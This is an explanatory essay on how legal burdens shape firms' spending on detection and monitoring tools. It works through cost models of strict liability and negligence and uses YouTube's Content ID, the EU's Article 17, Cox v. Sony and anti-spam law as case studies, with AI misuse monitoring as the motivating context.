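# How the allocation of legal burdens drives investment in AI monitoring tools

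## How a legal duty creates demand for detection tools

Legislatures, regulators and courts allocate legal burdens when they decide who must look for wrongdoing, stop it, report it or pay for it afterwards. They often place the burden on someone other than the wrongdoer, such as the bank that carried a transfer or the website that hosted a pirated film. That party then has a reason to buy detection tools, meaning technology that finds, blocks, traces or records prohibited conduct or content. Lawmakers now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), for instance over who should watch for misuse of an AI model, or who should check what an AI system did on someone's behalf.

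How much a firm spends on detection tools, and which ones it buys, depends heavily on the form of the legal burden. The same firm may buy different products under a rule that makes it pay for every loss than under one that makes it pay only when it was careless. Some rules lead it to buy nothing, and a few give it a reason not to find out what happens in its own business. Lawyers and economists worked out most of this reasoning decades ago for polluters, employers and accountants, and much of it applies to software.

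### Forms of the burden

Under strict liability, the liable party pays for the harm however careful it was. American companies are, on paper, in roughly this position when their staff commit crimes at work. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes the law as one under which a company can be guilty because of a truck driver or a clerk, even one who disobeyed express instructions. Under negligence, the liable party pays only if it took less care than the law required. A well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand treats a firm as careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would avert.

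A duty to monitor requires a firm to look for wrongdoing, and a regulator can enforce it before any harm has happened. A duty to act on notice starts when someone tells the firm about a particular wrong, and it creates more demand for software that handles complaints than for software that searches for wrongdoing. A reimbursement rule makes a named party repay the victim's loss. A safe harbour protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions, so its effect on spending depends almost entirely on those conditions. Firms buy filters if the safe harbour requires them, but they have some reason to avoid finding out about wrongdoing if it protects only firms that did not know. Statutes usually combine several of these forms.

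### Whom to burden

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) summarises an approach to allocating accident costs that the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi had developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). On grounds of efficiency, the law should minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them, rather than the number of accidents. For accidents and pollution, this suggests placing the cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". Where nobody knows who that is, Calabresi and Melamed would place the cost on the party that can most easily induce the cheapest avoider to act. That fallback may matter more for detection tools than the main rule, because few of the firms under a legal burden are good at writing detection software. A bank that cannot build a fraud model, for example, can pay a company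 that can.

They also argue that an official who dictates the precaution has to know the costs and benefits of every alternative, while an official who only makes someone pay can leave the comparison to that party. Efficiency is only one of their grounds for deciding who pays. They give separate weight to the distribution of wealth, and a legislature might well spare fraud victims a loss they could have avoided cheaply.

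*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) examines legal burdens that fall on someone who is neither the main wrongdoer nor the main beneficiary of the wrong. Kraakman defines a gatekeeper as a private party that can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, such as an accountant who will not approve a fraudulent client's books. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a more active version, in which regulators expect large firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect their business partners and to punish the violations they find.

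The usual reason to burden a gatekeeper is that suing the wrongdoer achieves little. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) list the obstacles online: the wrongdoer may be anonymous, beyond the reach of the courts, or judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay damages and so too little deterred by them. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made an opposing argument about product liability, which Amazon has since cited in court. They argued that buyers pay more for safe products, so sellers of widely sold goods already have a motive to make them safe, and lawsuits add cost without adding much safety. Spier and Van Loo accept that this could hold for mature products and well-informed customers, but they reply that a platform's users seldom know the risks, that platforms often earn money from the wrongdoers, and that many victims are not customers at all. When a fake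 pornographic video of a celebrity spreads on a social network, she is harmed whether or not she has an account there, and the network loses no money by displeasing her. The reply seems strongest for such bystanders and weaker for users who can leave.

### What the firm buys

A simple model shows how a burden turns into a purchase. Let *m* be the firm's spending on monitoring and *d(m)* the share of harm which that spending prevents. Let *N* be the number of harmful uses that people would make of the firm's service, *H* the harm from each, and *p* the chance that the firm has to pay for a harm that gets through. The firm chooses *m* to make this total as small as it can:

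*m* + (1 − *d(m)*) · *p* · *N* · *H*

The first term is the monitoring bill, and the second is what the firm expects to pay for the harm it failed to stop. The firm's total cost is lowest when *d′(m)* · *p* · *N* · *H* = 1, which means that the last dollar of monitoring saves exactly one dollar of expected payments. This assumes that each extra dollar prevents a little less harm than the one before. The total cost to society doesn't include *p*, because victims suffer the harm whether or not anyone compensates them. A firm that pays only some of the time therefore spends too little on monitoring.

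Suppose 1,000 harmful uses each cause $10,000 of harm, for a total of $10m. Tool A costs $1m and prevents 40% of the harm. Tool B costs $3m and prevents 70%. The firm's total costs under four rules are as follows. The negligence rows assume that a careless firm always pays.

| Rule | No tool | Tool A | Tool B | Firm buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, firm always pays | $10m | $7m | $6m | B |
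| Strict liability, firm pays half the time | $5m | $4m | $4.5m | A |
| Negligence, A is the required care | $10m | $1m | $3m | A |
| Negligence, B is the required care | $10m | $7m | $3m | B |

B is the better tool for society because it costs $2m more than A but prevents another $3m of harm. A strictly liable firm will choose B if it pays for more than two thirds of the harm that occurs. Between a quarter and two thirds it prefers A, and below a quarter it buys neither. These thresholds are one reason why seemingly procedural details, such as how easily a victim can prove who caused a loss, can decide which product a firm buys.

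In the third row, a firm with tool A has done what the law requires, so the victims bear the remaining $6m of harm. Tool B would cost the firm $2m more and save it nothing, so no firm buys it. A court that applied Hand's test correctly would require B, but it would have to know that B exists, what it costs and how well it works. If the court does know, negligence rewards buying B more than strict liability does, because a firm that meets the standard avoids the whole payment, while a strictly liable firm only reduces it. Firms then keep buying B even when *p* falls to just above one third. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on whether the court or the firm is better informed, and partly on how many wrongs lead to a payment.

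The number of harmful uses also depends partly on the firm, because a bigger service attracts more of them. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, showed that a party that takes due care under negligence ignores the remaining accident losses when it decides how much of the activity to do. In the example, the firm with tool A would ignore the $6m when deciding how much to expand. Under strict liability, it would include that sum in its costs and prices.

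The model leaves out insolvency and false positives, both of which matter a good deal in practice. With full strict liability the cheapest choice costs the firm $6m, so a firm with assets of less than $6m loses everything whichever tool it picks, and has no financial reason to pick any. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that in such cases regulators may need to inspect a firm's monitoring, and punish its shortcomings, before any wrongdoing is discovered. A false positive is lawful conduct or content that a tool wrongly flags. Suppose that tool B also blocks lawful uses worth $1.5m to customers, and tool A blocks none. The total cost to society is then $7.5m with B and $7m with A, yet a strictly liable firm still buys B unless those customers can make it bear their loss. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, treat investment as just one effect of stricter liability,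 alongside changes in prices, contract terms and business models.

### Tools that record without preventing

Both tools discussed so far stop harm. Many detection tools instead produce information in logs, recordings or audit reports, and strict liability can reduce demand for these tools.

Suppose a firm causes $10m of harm and can buy a $1m tool that records 40% of the harm after the event but prevents none of it. Victims recover for 80% of recorded harm but only 10% of unrecorded harm, because without records they can prove little. Without the tool, the firm pays $1m in damages. With it, the firm pays $1m for the software, $3.2m for the recorded harm and $0.6m for the rest, a total of $4.8m, so it doesn't buy the tool. Higher damages would discourage it further. If the courts doubled every award, the firm would pay $2m without the tool and $8.6m with it.

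Arlen (1994) named this problem and proved it mathematically in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman built a wider theory on it that also accounts for the wrongs monitoring prevents. Suppose that five employees of a firm each commit a wrong if nobody monitors them, and the authorities detect each wrong with a probability of 1/5. If the firm monitors, only three employees commit the wrong, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2. With a fine of *F* per detected wrong, the firm expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F*, or *F*, without monitoring. With monitoring, it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × *F*, or 1.5*F*, plus the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore expects to pay more if it monitors, even though monitoring prevents two of the five wrongs. Raising the fine does not solve the problem, because the expected fines with and without monitoring both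 grow in proportion to *F*.

Monitoring lowers a firm's expected fines by deterring some wrongs, but raises them by exposing more of the wrongs that remain. Even when the deterrent effect is larger, a firm facing ordinary fines monitors too little, because exposure offsets part of its gain from deterrence. A much larger fine could correct this, but the firm would then overpay for the remaining wrongs, spend too much on other precautions, and cut back useful business.

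A firm cannot easily escape liability by monitoring in secret. Prosecutors can subpoena its records, companies in the United States have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, and some statutes provide rewards for employees who come forward. Arlen and Kraakman cite the investment firm Princeton Newport, where the government drew evidence of alleged wrongdoing from the firm's documents and tapes of its traders' calls. How often real firms keep fewer records for this reason has to be measured, because it cannot be derived from the algebra.

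The argument applies to what Arlen and Kraakman call policing measures, which make wrongdoers more likely to be caught. It does not apply to preventive measures, which make a wrong harder or less profitable without changing the chance of detection. For prevention they prefer strict liability, because it uses the firm's own knowledge of what works and doesn't require a judge to design the precautions. Many tools both prevent and police. A filter that blocks forbidden uploads is purely preventive unless it also keeps a log, which makes it partly a policing measure. A strictly liable firm might well buy the filter and switch off the log.

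### Lower sanctions for firms that look

One remedy is to forbid the use of a firm's own findings against it. Several American states did something like this for environmental audits in the 1990s. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that it works. If the findings stay secret from everyone, the authorities cannot use them against the guilty employees either, and much of the deterrence is lost. If the authorities may use the findings against the employees but not against the firm, few firms will trust them to respect that limit.

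Another remedy is to reduce the fine as detection improves, so that the expected payment for each wrong always equals the harm, *h*. Detecting more wrongs then doesn't increase the firm's expected fines. But a broker usually cannot tell whether the firm is taping his calls or whether anyone listens to the tapes. If he believes the firm's announcement that it monitors calls, the firm can deter him without paying to tape them. Because he can work this out too, he may not believe the announcement.

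As a remedy, Arlen and Kraakman favour two levels of sanction. Every firm pays something for its employees' wrongs, but a firm that monitored well, investigated and reported what it found pays much less than one that did not. Each sanction equals the harm from a wrong, *h*, divided by the probability of detection given the firm's conduct. In the example with five employees, a firm that failed to monitor would pay 5*h* for each detected wrong, and one that did its duty would pay 2*h*. The firm that does not monitor therefore expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × 5*h* = 5*h*. The firm that does its duty expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × 2*h* = 3*h*, plus the cost of monitoring. The difference of 2*h* equals the harm from the two wrongs that monitoring deterred, so the firm monitors exactly when monitoring costs less than the harm it prevents.

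The firm must also have a reason to report what it finds. If it reports, it pays 2*h* for certain. If it keeps quiet, it pays 5*h* only if the government finds out by itself, so silence costs less on average whenever that chance is below 40%. The sanction for silence then has to rise until reporting costs less on average.

Leniency for firms that record achieves little unless firms without records face a heavy penalty. In the earlier example, the firm with no recording tool paid only $1m in damages. The tool also costs $1m, so the firm would gain nothing by buying it, even if recording gave it complete immunity. The law would have to make firms without records pay more, perhaps by having courts presume against them. With the other numbers unchanged, the tool would be worth buying only if victims of such firms recovered more than 48% of their losses.

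Practice in the United States has moved partly in this direction. Arlen (2022) describes federal policy as combining broad corporate liability with rewards for firms that report themselves and cooperate fully. According to Arlen and Kahan, in *Corporate Governance Regulation Through Non-Prosecution*, firms that do both before they face a threat of detection are seldom prosecuted. But they also find that the fine reductions in the federal sentencing guidelines are too small to motivate larger firms. In some firms, they add, top managers benefit from weak monitoring, so a sanction on the firm does not reach the people who decide. For those firms, they recommend imposing duties on named individuals or shifting control over monitoring to outsiders.

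Gatekeepers outside the firm can also gain from not looking. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a plan that would require them to report and would protect those that report and continue to act in good faith from later claims. The trigger for this duty is worded so that a gatekeeper cannot easily avoid the duty by taking a "head-in-the-sand" approach.

All such schemes need a court or regulator that can recognise good monitoring. Firms monitor too little if the standard is too low and too much if it is too high, and uncertainty about the standard distorts their choices even when courts are right on average. Arlen and Kraakman expect judges to assess the use of cameras and tape recorders better than human diligence, since a court can check afterwards whether a machine was running. Duty-based rules therefore probably encourage firms to invest in technology rather than staff.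 They could also reward firms for choosing a tool that looks thorough in court over one that detects more.

### Standards of care and new technology

In the negligence example, Tool B was a finished product, and the only obstacle to its use was that the law did not require it. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014), in *Innovative Negligence Rules*, study a harder situation, where a firm can adopt a new technology but a court cannot verify the cost. The court then does not know whether adoption was worthwhile, so it cannot declare that a careful firm would have adopted the technology. Firms may adopt too little or too much.

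Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard keeps whatever it saves on precautions, while victims get the benefit of any fall in the remaining harm. The firm will therefore tend to neglect a technology that mainly protects victims, and be too keen on one that saves it money but leaves victims slightly worse off. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni propose making the standard of care depend on the technology in use, and setting it above or below the usual level according to whether the new technology reduces or increases expected harm.

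Using the earlier numbers, suppose the court lets firms keep tool A only if they also employ human reviewers at a cost of $2.5m. Keeping A now costs $3.5m and switching to B costs $3m, so firms switch even though no court has ordered them to buy B. The drawback is that the court deliberately sets the wrong standard for firms that keep A, some of which may have good reasons to keep it.

In the working version of their article, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013) also conclude that strict liability suits cases where the injurer can adopt a harm-reducing technology, and negligence suits cases where the victim can, because a victim who always gets full compensation has little reason to adopt one. They advise courts to base the standard mainly on the safety a party achieves and less on what it spends. For example, a firm that learns to stop 40% of harm for $600,000 gains nothing if the rule requires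 it to spend $1m, but keeps $400,000 if the rule requires it to stop 40% of harm. An outcome standard therefore rewards cheaper ways of reaching the target, but offers no reward for exceeding it.

### Buying, building and developing for sale

A firm can meet a legal burden by buying a tool from a vendor or building its own, and the vendor separately decides whether to develop a tool to sell. The model best describes the decision to buy, because a buyer compares prices and performance that it roughly knows and can change supplier if the law changes.

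A firm that builds its own detection tool pays most of the cost before it knows whether the tool works. It can spread that cost only over its own cases, which favours firms with very many cases. Under negligence, a successful tool may also show the court that better detection was possible all along, and so raise the standard the firm has to meet. A firm that buys standard products mostly avoids this risk, but it is tempted to pay for the appearance of care. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, argue that enforcers should not be lenient with firms for relying on outside compliance experts unless those experts face a real threat of liability or at least have to be transparent about their work.

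Buyers' liability limits what a vendor can charge. If tool A sells for $1m, a firm that always pays for harm would pay up to $4m for tool B, and one that pays half the time would pay up to $2.5m. A firm that faces a negligence rule with A as the required care would pay no more for B than the $1m it pays for A. Whether these prices cover the cost of development depends on how many buyers there are and how easily rivals can copy the tool.

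*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) presents one of the few models that treat development and adoption as separate decisions. A manufacturer of self-driving cars decides how much to invest in safety, and drivers decide whether to buy the car and so pass their liability to the manufacturer. In the model, strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers leads to more efficient research spending and more adoption than negligence does. This result applies most naturally to tools that prevent harm. A recording tool, unlike a car that avoids a collision, creates new evidence against its owner, so strictly liable customers may prefer not to have one.

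## Copyright: notice and takedown, and YouTube's Content ID

American copyright law gives online platforms a safe harbour if they respond to complaints, without requiring them to monitor for infringement. Congress created the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, after internet companies asked for protection from liability for their users' copying. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) sets out the conditions in section 512 of the act for a company that hosts users' material. The host must quickly remove infringing material once a rightsholder notifies it or it learns of the infringement in another way. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also have and reasonably apply a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate cases.

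Rightsholders therefore bear the cost of searching, so they buy the search tools rather than the platform. For example, when Sony and other record companies went after file-sharers in 2013 and 2014, a specialist company called MarkMonitor traced the internet addresses for them.

Section 512 also gives a host a mild reason not to look for infringing clips, since the host has to remove any it finds. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court made it safer to wait for a notice. It held that a host has to act only when it knows of specific infringing items, because a duty to act on general suspicion would in effect require it to search. It also held that the mere power to delete a file does not amount to the "right and ability to control" infringement. Leval (2025), writing for the same court, again relied on section 512 in ruling for Vimeo, a video site sued by owners of music recordings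 over songs in its users' videos.

YouTube nevertheless scans every upload for copyrighted works. It has done so since 2007 with a system called Content ID.

### How Content ID works

An approved rightsholder, such as a film studio or record label, gives YouTube a reference file of the work and states which rights it owns in which countries. YouTube turns the file into a fingerprint, a compact digital description of the sound or picture, and compares uploads with it. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for music, based on a patent by Google employees. The software first looks for the same recording and, if it finds none, compares melodies, so it can recognise a new performance of a song. A fingerprint can only find works that are already in the library, so it is little help with newly generated AI content. Some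 laws instead require AI companies to mark that content.

The rightsholder decides in advance what happens after a match. It can block the video, leave it up and track its audience, or monetise it by taking advertising revenue that would otherwise go to the uploader. Rightsholders can set these policies by country, so the same video may earn money in one country and be unavailable in another. When a match is uncertain, the software can queue the claim for manual review.

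An uploader who disagrees can dispute the claim. The rightsholder then has 30 days to release or uphold it, and the claim lapses if the rightsholder does nothing. If the rightsholder upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the rightsholder has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal takedown request. If the request succeeds, YouTube removes the video and puts a "strike" against the uploader's channel. If the uploader contests the removal, YouTube restores the video and the rightsholder has to go to court. YouTube holds the advertising revenue until the dispute ends.

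Rightsholders made 722 million claims through Content ID in the first half of 2021, according to YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021). TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports annual totals of 2.2 billion in 2024 and 2.5 billion in 2025. Content ID now accounts for more than 99% of copyright actions on YouTube.

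### Why YouTube built a tool the law did not require

Arnórsson and colleagues attribute Content ID to legal pressure. The media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1bn in 2007, music labels threatened similar action, and YouTube launched the system that year. YouTube could not know how generously the courts would read the safe harbour in section 512, and earlier rulings gave it reason to worry. In 2001, an appeals court found that the file-sharing service Napster was probably liable, in part because it had failed to police its own index. In 2005, the Supreme Court treated the lack of filtering tools at Grokster, a successor to Napster, as evidence that the company intended its users to infringe, though the court said this would not have been enough by itself. A filter was therefore a sensible precaution in case the safe harbour did not protect YouTube.

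The lawsuit is a poor explanation for Content ID's later growth, which continued after the 2012 ruling removed much of the legal threat. Tubefilter (2016) put total payments to rightsholders at $2bn, twice the 2014 figure.

Licensing gave YouTube a reason to identify music before Viacom sued. In September 2006, six months before the suit, YouTube and Warner Music announced a revenue-sharing deal that relied on a planned system for identifying Warner's music and reporting royalties. A platform cannot pay for the songs in its users' videos until it knows which songs they are and who owns them. A single soundtrack may require licences from a composer, a publisher, a collecting society and a record label, and the owners can differ between countries. But the licensing motive also depends partly on the law, since a label can charge more for a licence if it can credibly threaten to sue.

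Advertising is probably the main reason for the later growth. Rightsholders monetise more than 90% of their claims, and by December 2024 they had received over $12bn through Content ID. Grosse Ruse-Khan, in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, describes a shift from blocking users' uploads to making money from them. Unlike a blocked video, a monetised one can earn money for both the platform and the rightsholder. Google has reportedly invested over $100m in Content ID, and YouTube now puts the cost of developing and running all its copyright tools at "hundreds of millions of dollars". The payments are far larger than that cost, although they are rightsholders' income and not YouTube's profit.

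Advertising revenue can change which tool a firm buys in the model of monitoring. A firm that paid for half the harm preferred tool A to the better tool B, because A left it $0.5m better off. If B also earned the firm $0.6m more in advertising than A, the firm would buy B without any change in the law. Monetisation also makes it less risky for YouTube to look for infringement. A match gives YouTube the kind of specific knowledge that section 512 requires it to act on, but the rightsholder has already told YouTube whether to remove such videos or leave them up with permission.

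In 2007, however, this income was speculative, and total payments did not reach $1bn until 2014. Most plausibly, liability and licensing led YouTube to build the system, and advertising then paid for its expansion. That limits how far other industries can copy the example, since a bank that detects a fraudulent transfer, for instance, has nothing comparable to sell.

### Who has access, and how disputes end

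YouTube reserves Content ID for rightsholders with large catalogues and the staff to manage claims. In 2025, 7,626 rightsholders had access and 4,454 used it, while 295,531 filed removal requests through the public web form. Access has narrowed since late 2022, when YouTube counted more than 9,000 Content ID partners, while claims have multiplied. Smaller rightsholders can use Content ID through an intermediary, usually for a fee or a share of the revenue.

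The official reason for the restriction is that one bad reference file can produce thousands of false claims. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* describes how a news channel uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA.

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and 67% of those disputes ended in their favour. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the rightsholder had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

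The low dispute rate is weak evidence that the claims are accurate. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that many creators are afraid to dispute claims because a takedown request could follow, and they would lose their channel after enough strikes. One music reviewer accepts every claim and gives up most or all of the direct income from the videos, because contesting the claims would take months. The high success rate is also hard to interpret, because YouTube counts a dispute as a win for the uploader if the rightsholder lets the 30 days run out. Arnórsson and colleagues cite a small study of 29 disputed claims in which rightsholders released eight and let the other 21 expire.

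### Correct matches and wrong claims

To measure errors directly, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded music whose legal status they already knew. Their study, a draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) conference, separates the question of whether Content ID recognises a work from the question of whether anybody should have claimed it. The dispute figures combine the two.

The researchers put the music in videos with a blank screen and kept them private, though Content ID still scanned them. One sample was 30-second extracts from copyrighted commercial recordings. Another combined classical compositions whose copyright had expired with recordings under free licences, which YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID claims.

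| Sample | Correct outcome | Videos claimed | Claims that named the right work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 copyrighted recordings | Claim | 54.7% | 97.9% |
| 790 free classical recordings | No claim | 45.4% | 92.6% |

Content ID's matching is very good, and most problems come from its reference library and the information attached to it. For tracks of average popularity, Content ID claimed about 90% of recordings from the three major labels and 58% of those from independent labels. The gap was widest for obscure tracks. Some claims may be missing because small labels decided the likely revenue wasn't worth the fees, rather than because the system failed.

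The software usually recognised the composition in the classical recordings, but it always matched the performance to the wrong recording. It might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another artist's recording from 2010, for example. Some claims also rested on false ownership data. One claimant appeared in 81 of the 417 claims. Some of its claims, or those of its affiliates, named the wrong composer, such as one that credited a piece by Haydn to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. Arnórsson and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with "copyfraud", the false assertion of copyright over free works.

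Another test covered 630 compositions that were still under copyright in the European Union, some of which had entered the public domain in the United States. Claims on the public domain works still applied in the United States 49% of the time, compared with 62% for works still under copyright there. Among works by the same composer, the difference was less than ten percentage points. YouTube does not require rightsholders to enter an expiry date, so they have to update the system themselves when a copyright ends.

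These samples do not represent all of YouTube, so the 45.4% is not an estimate of the overall share of Content ID claims that are wrong. The researchers also did not test fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism.

Still, the errors are consistent with YouTube's incentives. A major label can sue YouTube or withhold its catalogue, while a pianist who loses a little advertising money to a false claim can do very little. YouTube therefore has good reason to invest in matching and much less reason to check who owns what. Better fingerprinting would fix only a small part of this problem. In a model that accompanies the study, a platform that maximises its own payoff typically restricts access and spends too little on the quality of its data.

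### Article 17 and the market for matching tools

The European Union has moved from a duty to act on notice towards a duty to monitor. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive makes platforms that share large amounts of users' content liable for infringing uploads unless they make best efforts to obtain licences and to keep out works that rightsholders have identified. They must also remove content promptly on notice and try to stop users from uploading it again. The directive rules out any general monitoring obligation, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that platforms that receive very large numbers of uploads cannot check them in advance without automatic filters.

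Thousands of people marched against the directive in 2019, and prominent internet pioneers had warned that it would build monitoring and censorship into platforms (Dergacheva, 2023, *Mandate to overblock*). Most creators interviewed for *We learn through mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) said they avoided some material or adjusted their work before posting it, because they feared copyright penalties and could not use the appeals process. Interviews cannot establish how much of this self-censorship the directive caused, since platforms were filtering long before it.

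Article 17 should in principle help companies such as Audible Magic, which sells matching technology to platforms. The article measures a platform's efforts against high industry standards, and the largest platforms' filters are likely to influence those standards. A mid-sized platform without a filter therefore risks liability, and it can buy one for far less than YouTube spent on Content ID. But it is unclear how much new business the vendors gained. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have systems modelled on Content ID, so much of any new demand would have to come from smaller services.

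For those services, the effort the directive requires depends on the platform's size and audience and on the cost of suitable tools. A platform that has operated in the EU for less than three years and has an annual turnover below €10m does not have to filter uploads in advance. It must seek licences and act on notices, and once it has more than five million monthly visitors it must also try to prevent repeat uploads. The exemption ends after three years, however small the platform's turnover. Small firms that survive that long are the natural customers for a cheap standard filter, and the cost matters most to them.

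### *Cox v. Sony*

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court weakened the threat of liability that makes the American safe harbour valuable. Sony and other record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who shared music files. Over two years, Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1bn, but all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable.

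Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. Rightsholders can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Keeping a customer the provider knows is infringing is not enough.

The chance that an internet access provider will have to pay for users' infringement (*p* in the model of monitoring) is now close to zero, and so is the amount worth spending on monitoring. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, objected that providers now face no realistic liability whatever they know or do. According to Mass Law Blog, she noted that Cox's own lawyer had conceded that the safe harbour would no longer "do anything at all" under such a rule. Bercu (2026) replies in *The Register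 of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* that the Court did not tell providers to ignore infringement. That is true, but the ruling doesn't give them a financial reason to act.

The ruling also makes it much less risky for an access provider to search its network for infringement, although the provider has little to gain from searching. Under the older test, a firm was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it, so a search could create evidence against the firm.

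The law is less settled for platforms that host content. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects the ruling to make it harder to hold platforms, including AI companies, liable for what their users do. The American record industry's trade body argued that the ruling matters only for internet providers, but the social network X (formerly Twitter) tried to use it against music publishers (Complete Music Update, 2026). The publishers had dropped their case by July, and Complete Music Update (2026) judged it quite weak after the ruling. But *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony*, on Eric Goldman's blog (2026), describes a judge who knew of the decision and still applied the older test to Twitter. Rightsholders can still argue that a host infringed directly, or that it profited from infringement it could have controlled. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory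 Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, therefore expects most providers to keep following section 512 for extra protection.

YouTube is unlikely to abandon Content ID, since the system still brings in advertising revenue and Article 17 still applies in Europe. The ruling may matter more for a new American platform that has no licences to protect and no income from claimed videos. Such a platform now has less reason to buy a filter, and music labels have less leverage to make it do so.

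AI companies have started to rely on the decision too. Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator, is using it to try to narrow a copyright suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios argue that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement.

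## Spam and robocalls: duties on senders, filters paid for by carriers

American law put duties on the senders of spam. It did not require email providers to filter spam or make them pay for the spam they delivered. In the model of monitoring, *p* was zero, so a firm that cared only about liability would have bought no filters. Email providers still spent heavily on them because spam cost them money directly. It filled their servers and annoyed their customers, who could move to a rival with a better filter.

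### The CAN-SPAM Act

In December 2003 Congress passed a law on commercial email known as the CAN-SPAM Act. The act lets companies send marketing email without asking first, but forbids false sender details and misleading subject lines. Each message must include a postal address and a way to opt out, and senders must honour opt-outs within ten business days. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, can enforce the act, as can state attorneys general and internet providers. People who merely receive spam cannot sue under it.

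Ordinary marketers had known addresses and something to lose, so they had good reason to comply. Spammers hid by forging sender addresses, passing messages through other people's servers, or sending them from hijacked computers, all of which the standard email protocol allowed (FTC 2004). Even when plaintiffs found a spammer, they often could not collect damages. Facebook won an $873m judgment against a Canadian spammer in 2008, for example, but he later filed for bankruptcy.

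The act created some demand for software that manages marketers' opt-out lists. But it gave spammers no reason to buy anything, and it left the cost of their messages with recipients and carriers.

### What spam cost, and who paid

Businesses were buying filters before CAN-SPAM existed. According to a slide from a March 2003 meeting of the IETF, an internet standards body, spending on anti-spam and content-filtering products would reach $650m that year.

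*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) gives the best-known estimate of spam's total cost, almost $20bn a year to American firms and consumers. It also uses the work of computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200m a year worldwide. Spam therefore cost others roughly $100 for every dollar it earned.

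About $14bn of the cost of spam was users' time. The campaign website Stop Junk Mail (2012) reconstructed the calculation. Rao and Reiley assumed that 1.2% of 90 billion daily spam messages reached an inbox, or about 394 billion a year. Deleting them at five seconds each takes 547.5 million hours, worth $13.7bn at $25 an hour. Spending on technology made up the other $6.5bn or so.

Both parts of the estimate are rough. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the economist Joshua Gans objects that deleting a message takes closer to one second, which cuts the cost of users' time to $2.8bn. He also calls the technology figure a guess and points out that it ignores what security companies gain from spam. At one second per message, the total falls to about $9bn and the ratio to about 46 to 1. Technology then accounts for around 70% of the cost, compared with a third in the original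 estimate.

The technology figure matters more to the question of who invests. Even if it is double the true amount, firms spent about 16 times as much on defence as spammers and their merchants earned. The spending was probably still worthwhile. Rao and Reiley calculated that without anti-spam technology users would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion, though they warned against taking the number literally because people would stop using email first. Gans prefers to treat the spending as the price of a system in which strangers can write to anyone.

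Filtering also favours large providers, which can spread the cost over many users. Gans attributes the high market shares of Yahoo, Microsoft and Google in email partly to their good filters. A provider could therefore gain customers by investing in a filter, as YouTube gained advertising from Content ID.

Filters also make spamming more expensive. Schneier (2005), in *Combating Spam*, points out that if filters catch 99% of spam, a spammer has to send 100 times as many messages to reach the same number of readers. This is a weaker deterrent than it sounds for a spammer who pays almost nothing per message, and the need to send more messages helps explain why so much of the traffic was spam that nobody read.

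### Legal protection for filtering

A filter that handles billions of messages will block some lawful ones, and their senders may want to sue. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 largely protects filter providers from such suits. One provision covers a service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", and an email provider would normally rely on it. The other covers those who supply others with the technical means to restrict such material, such as companies that sell filtering software.

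Congress passed section 230 partly in response to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, which ran online bulletin boards. The court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel because it exercised editorial control over the boards. A service that removed some bad posts was thus worse off in court than one that removed none. One of section 230's stated aims is to remove "disincentives for the development and utilization of blocking and filtering technologies".

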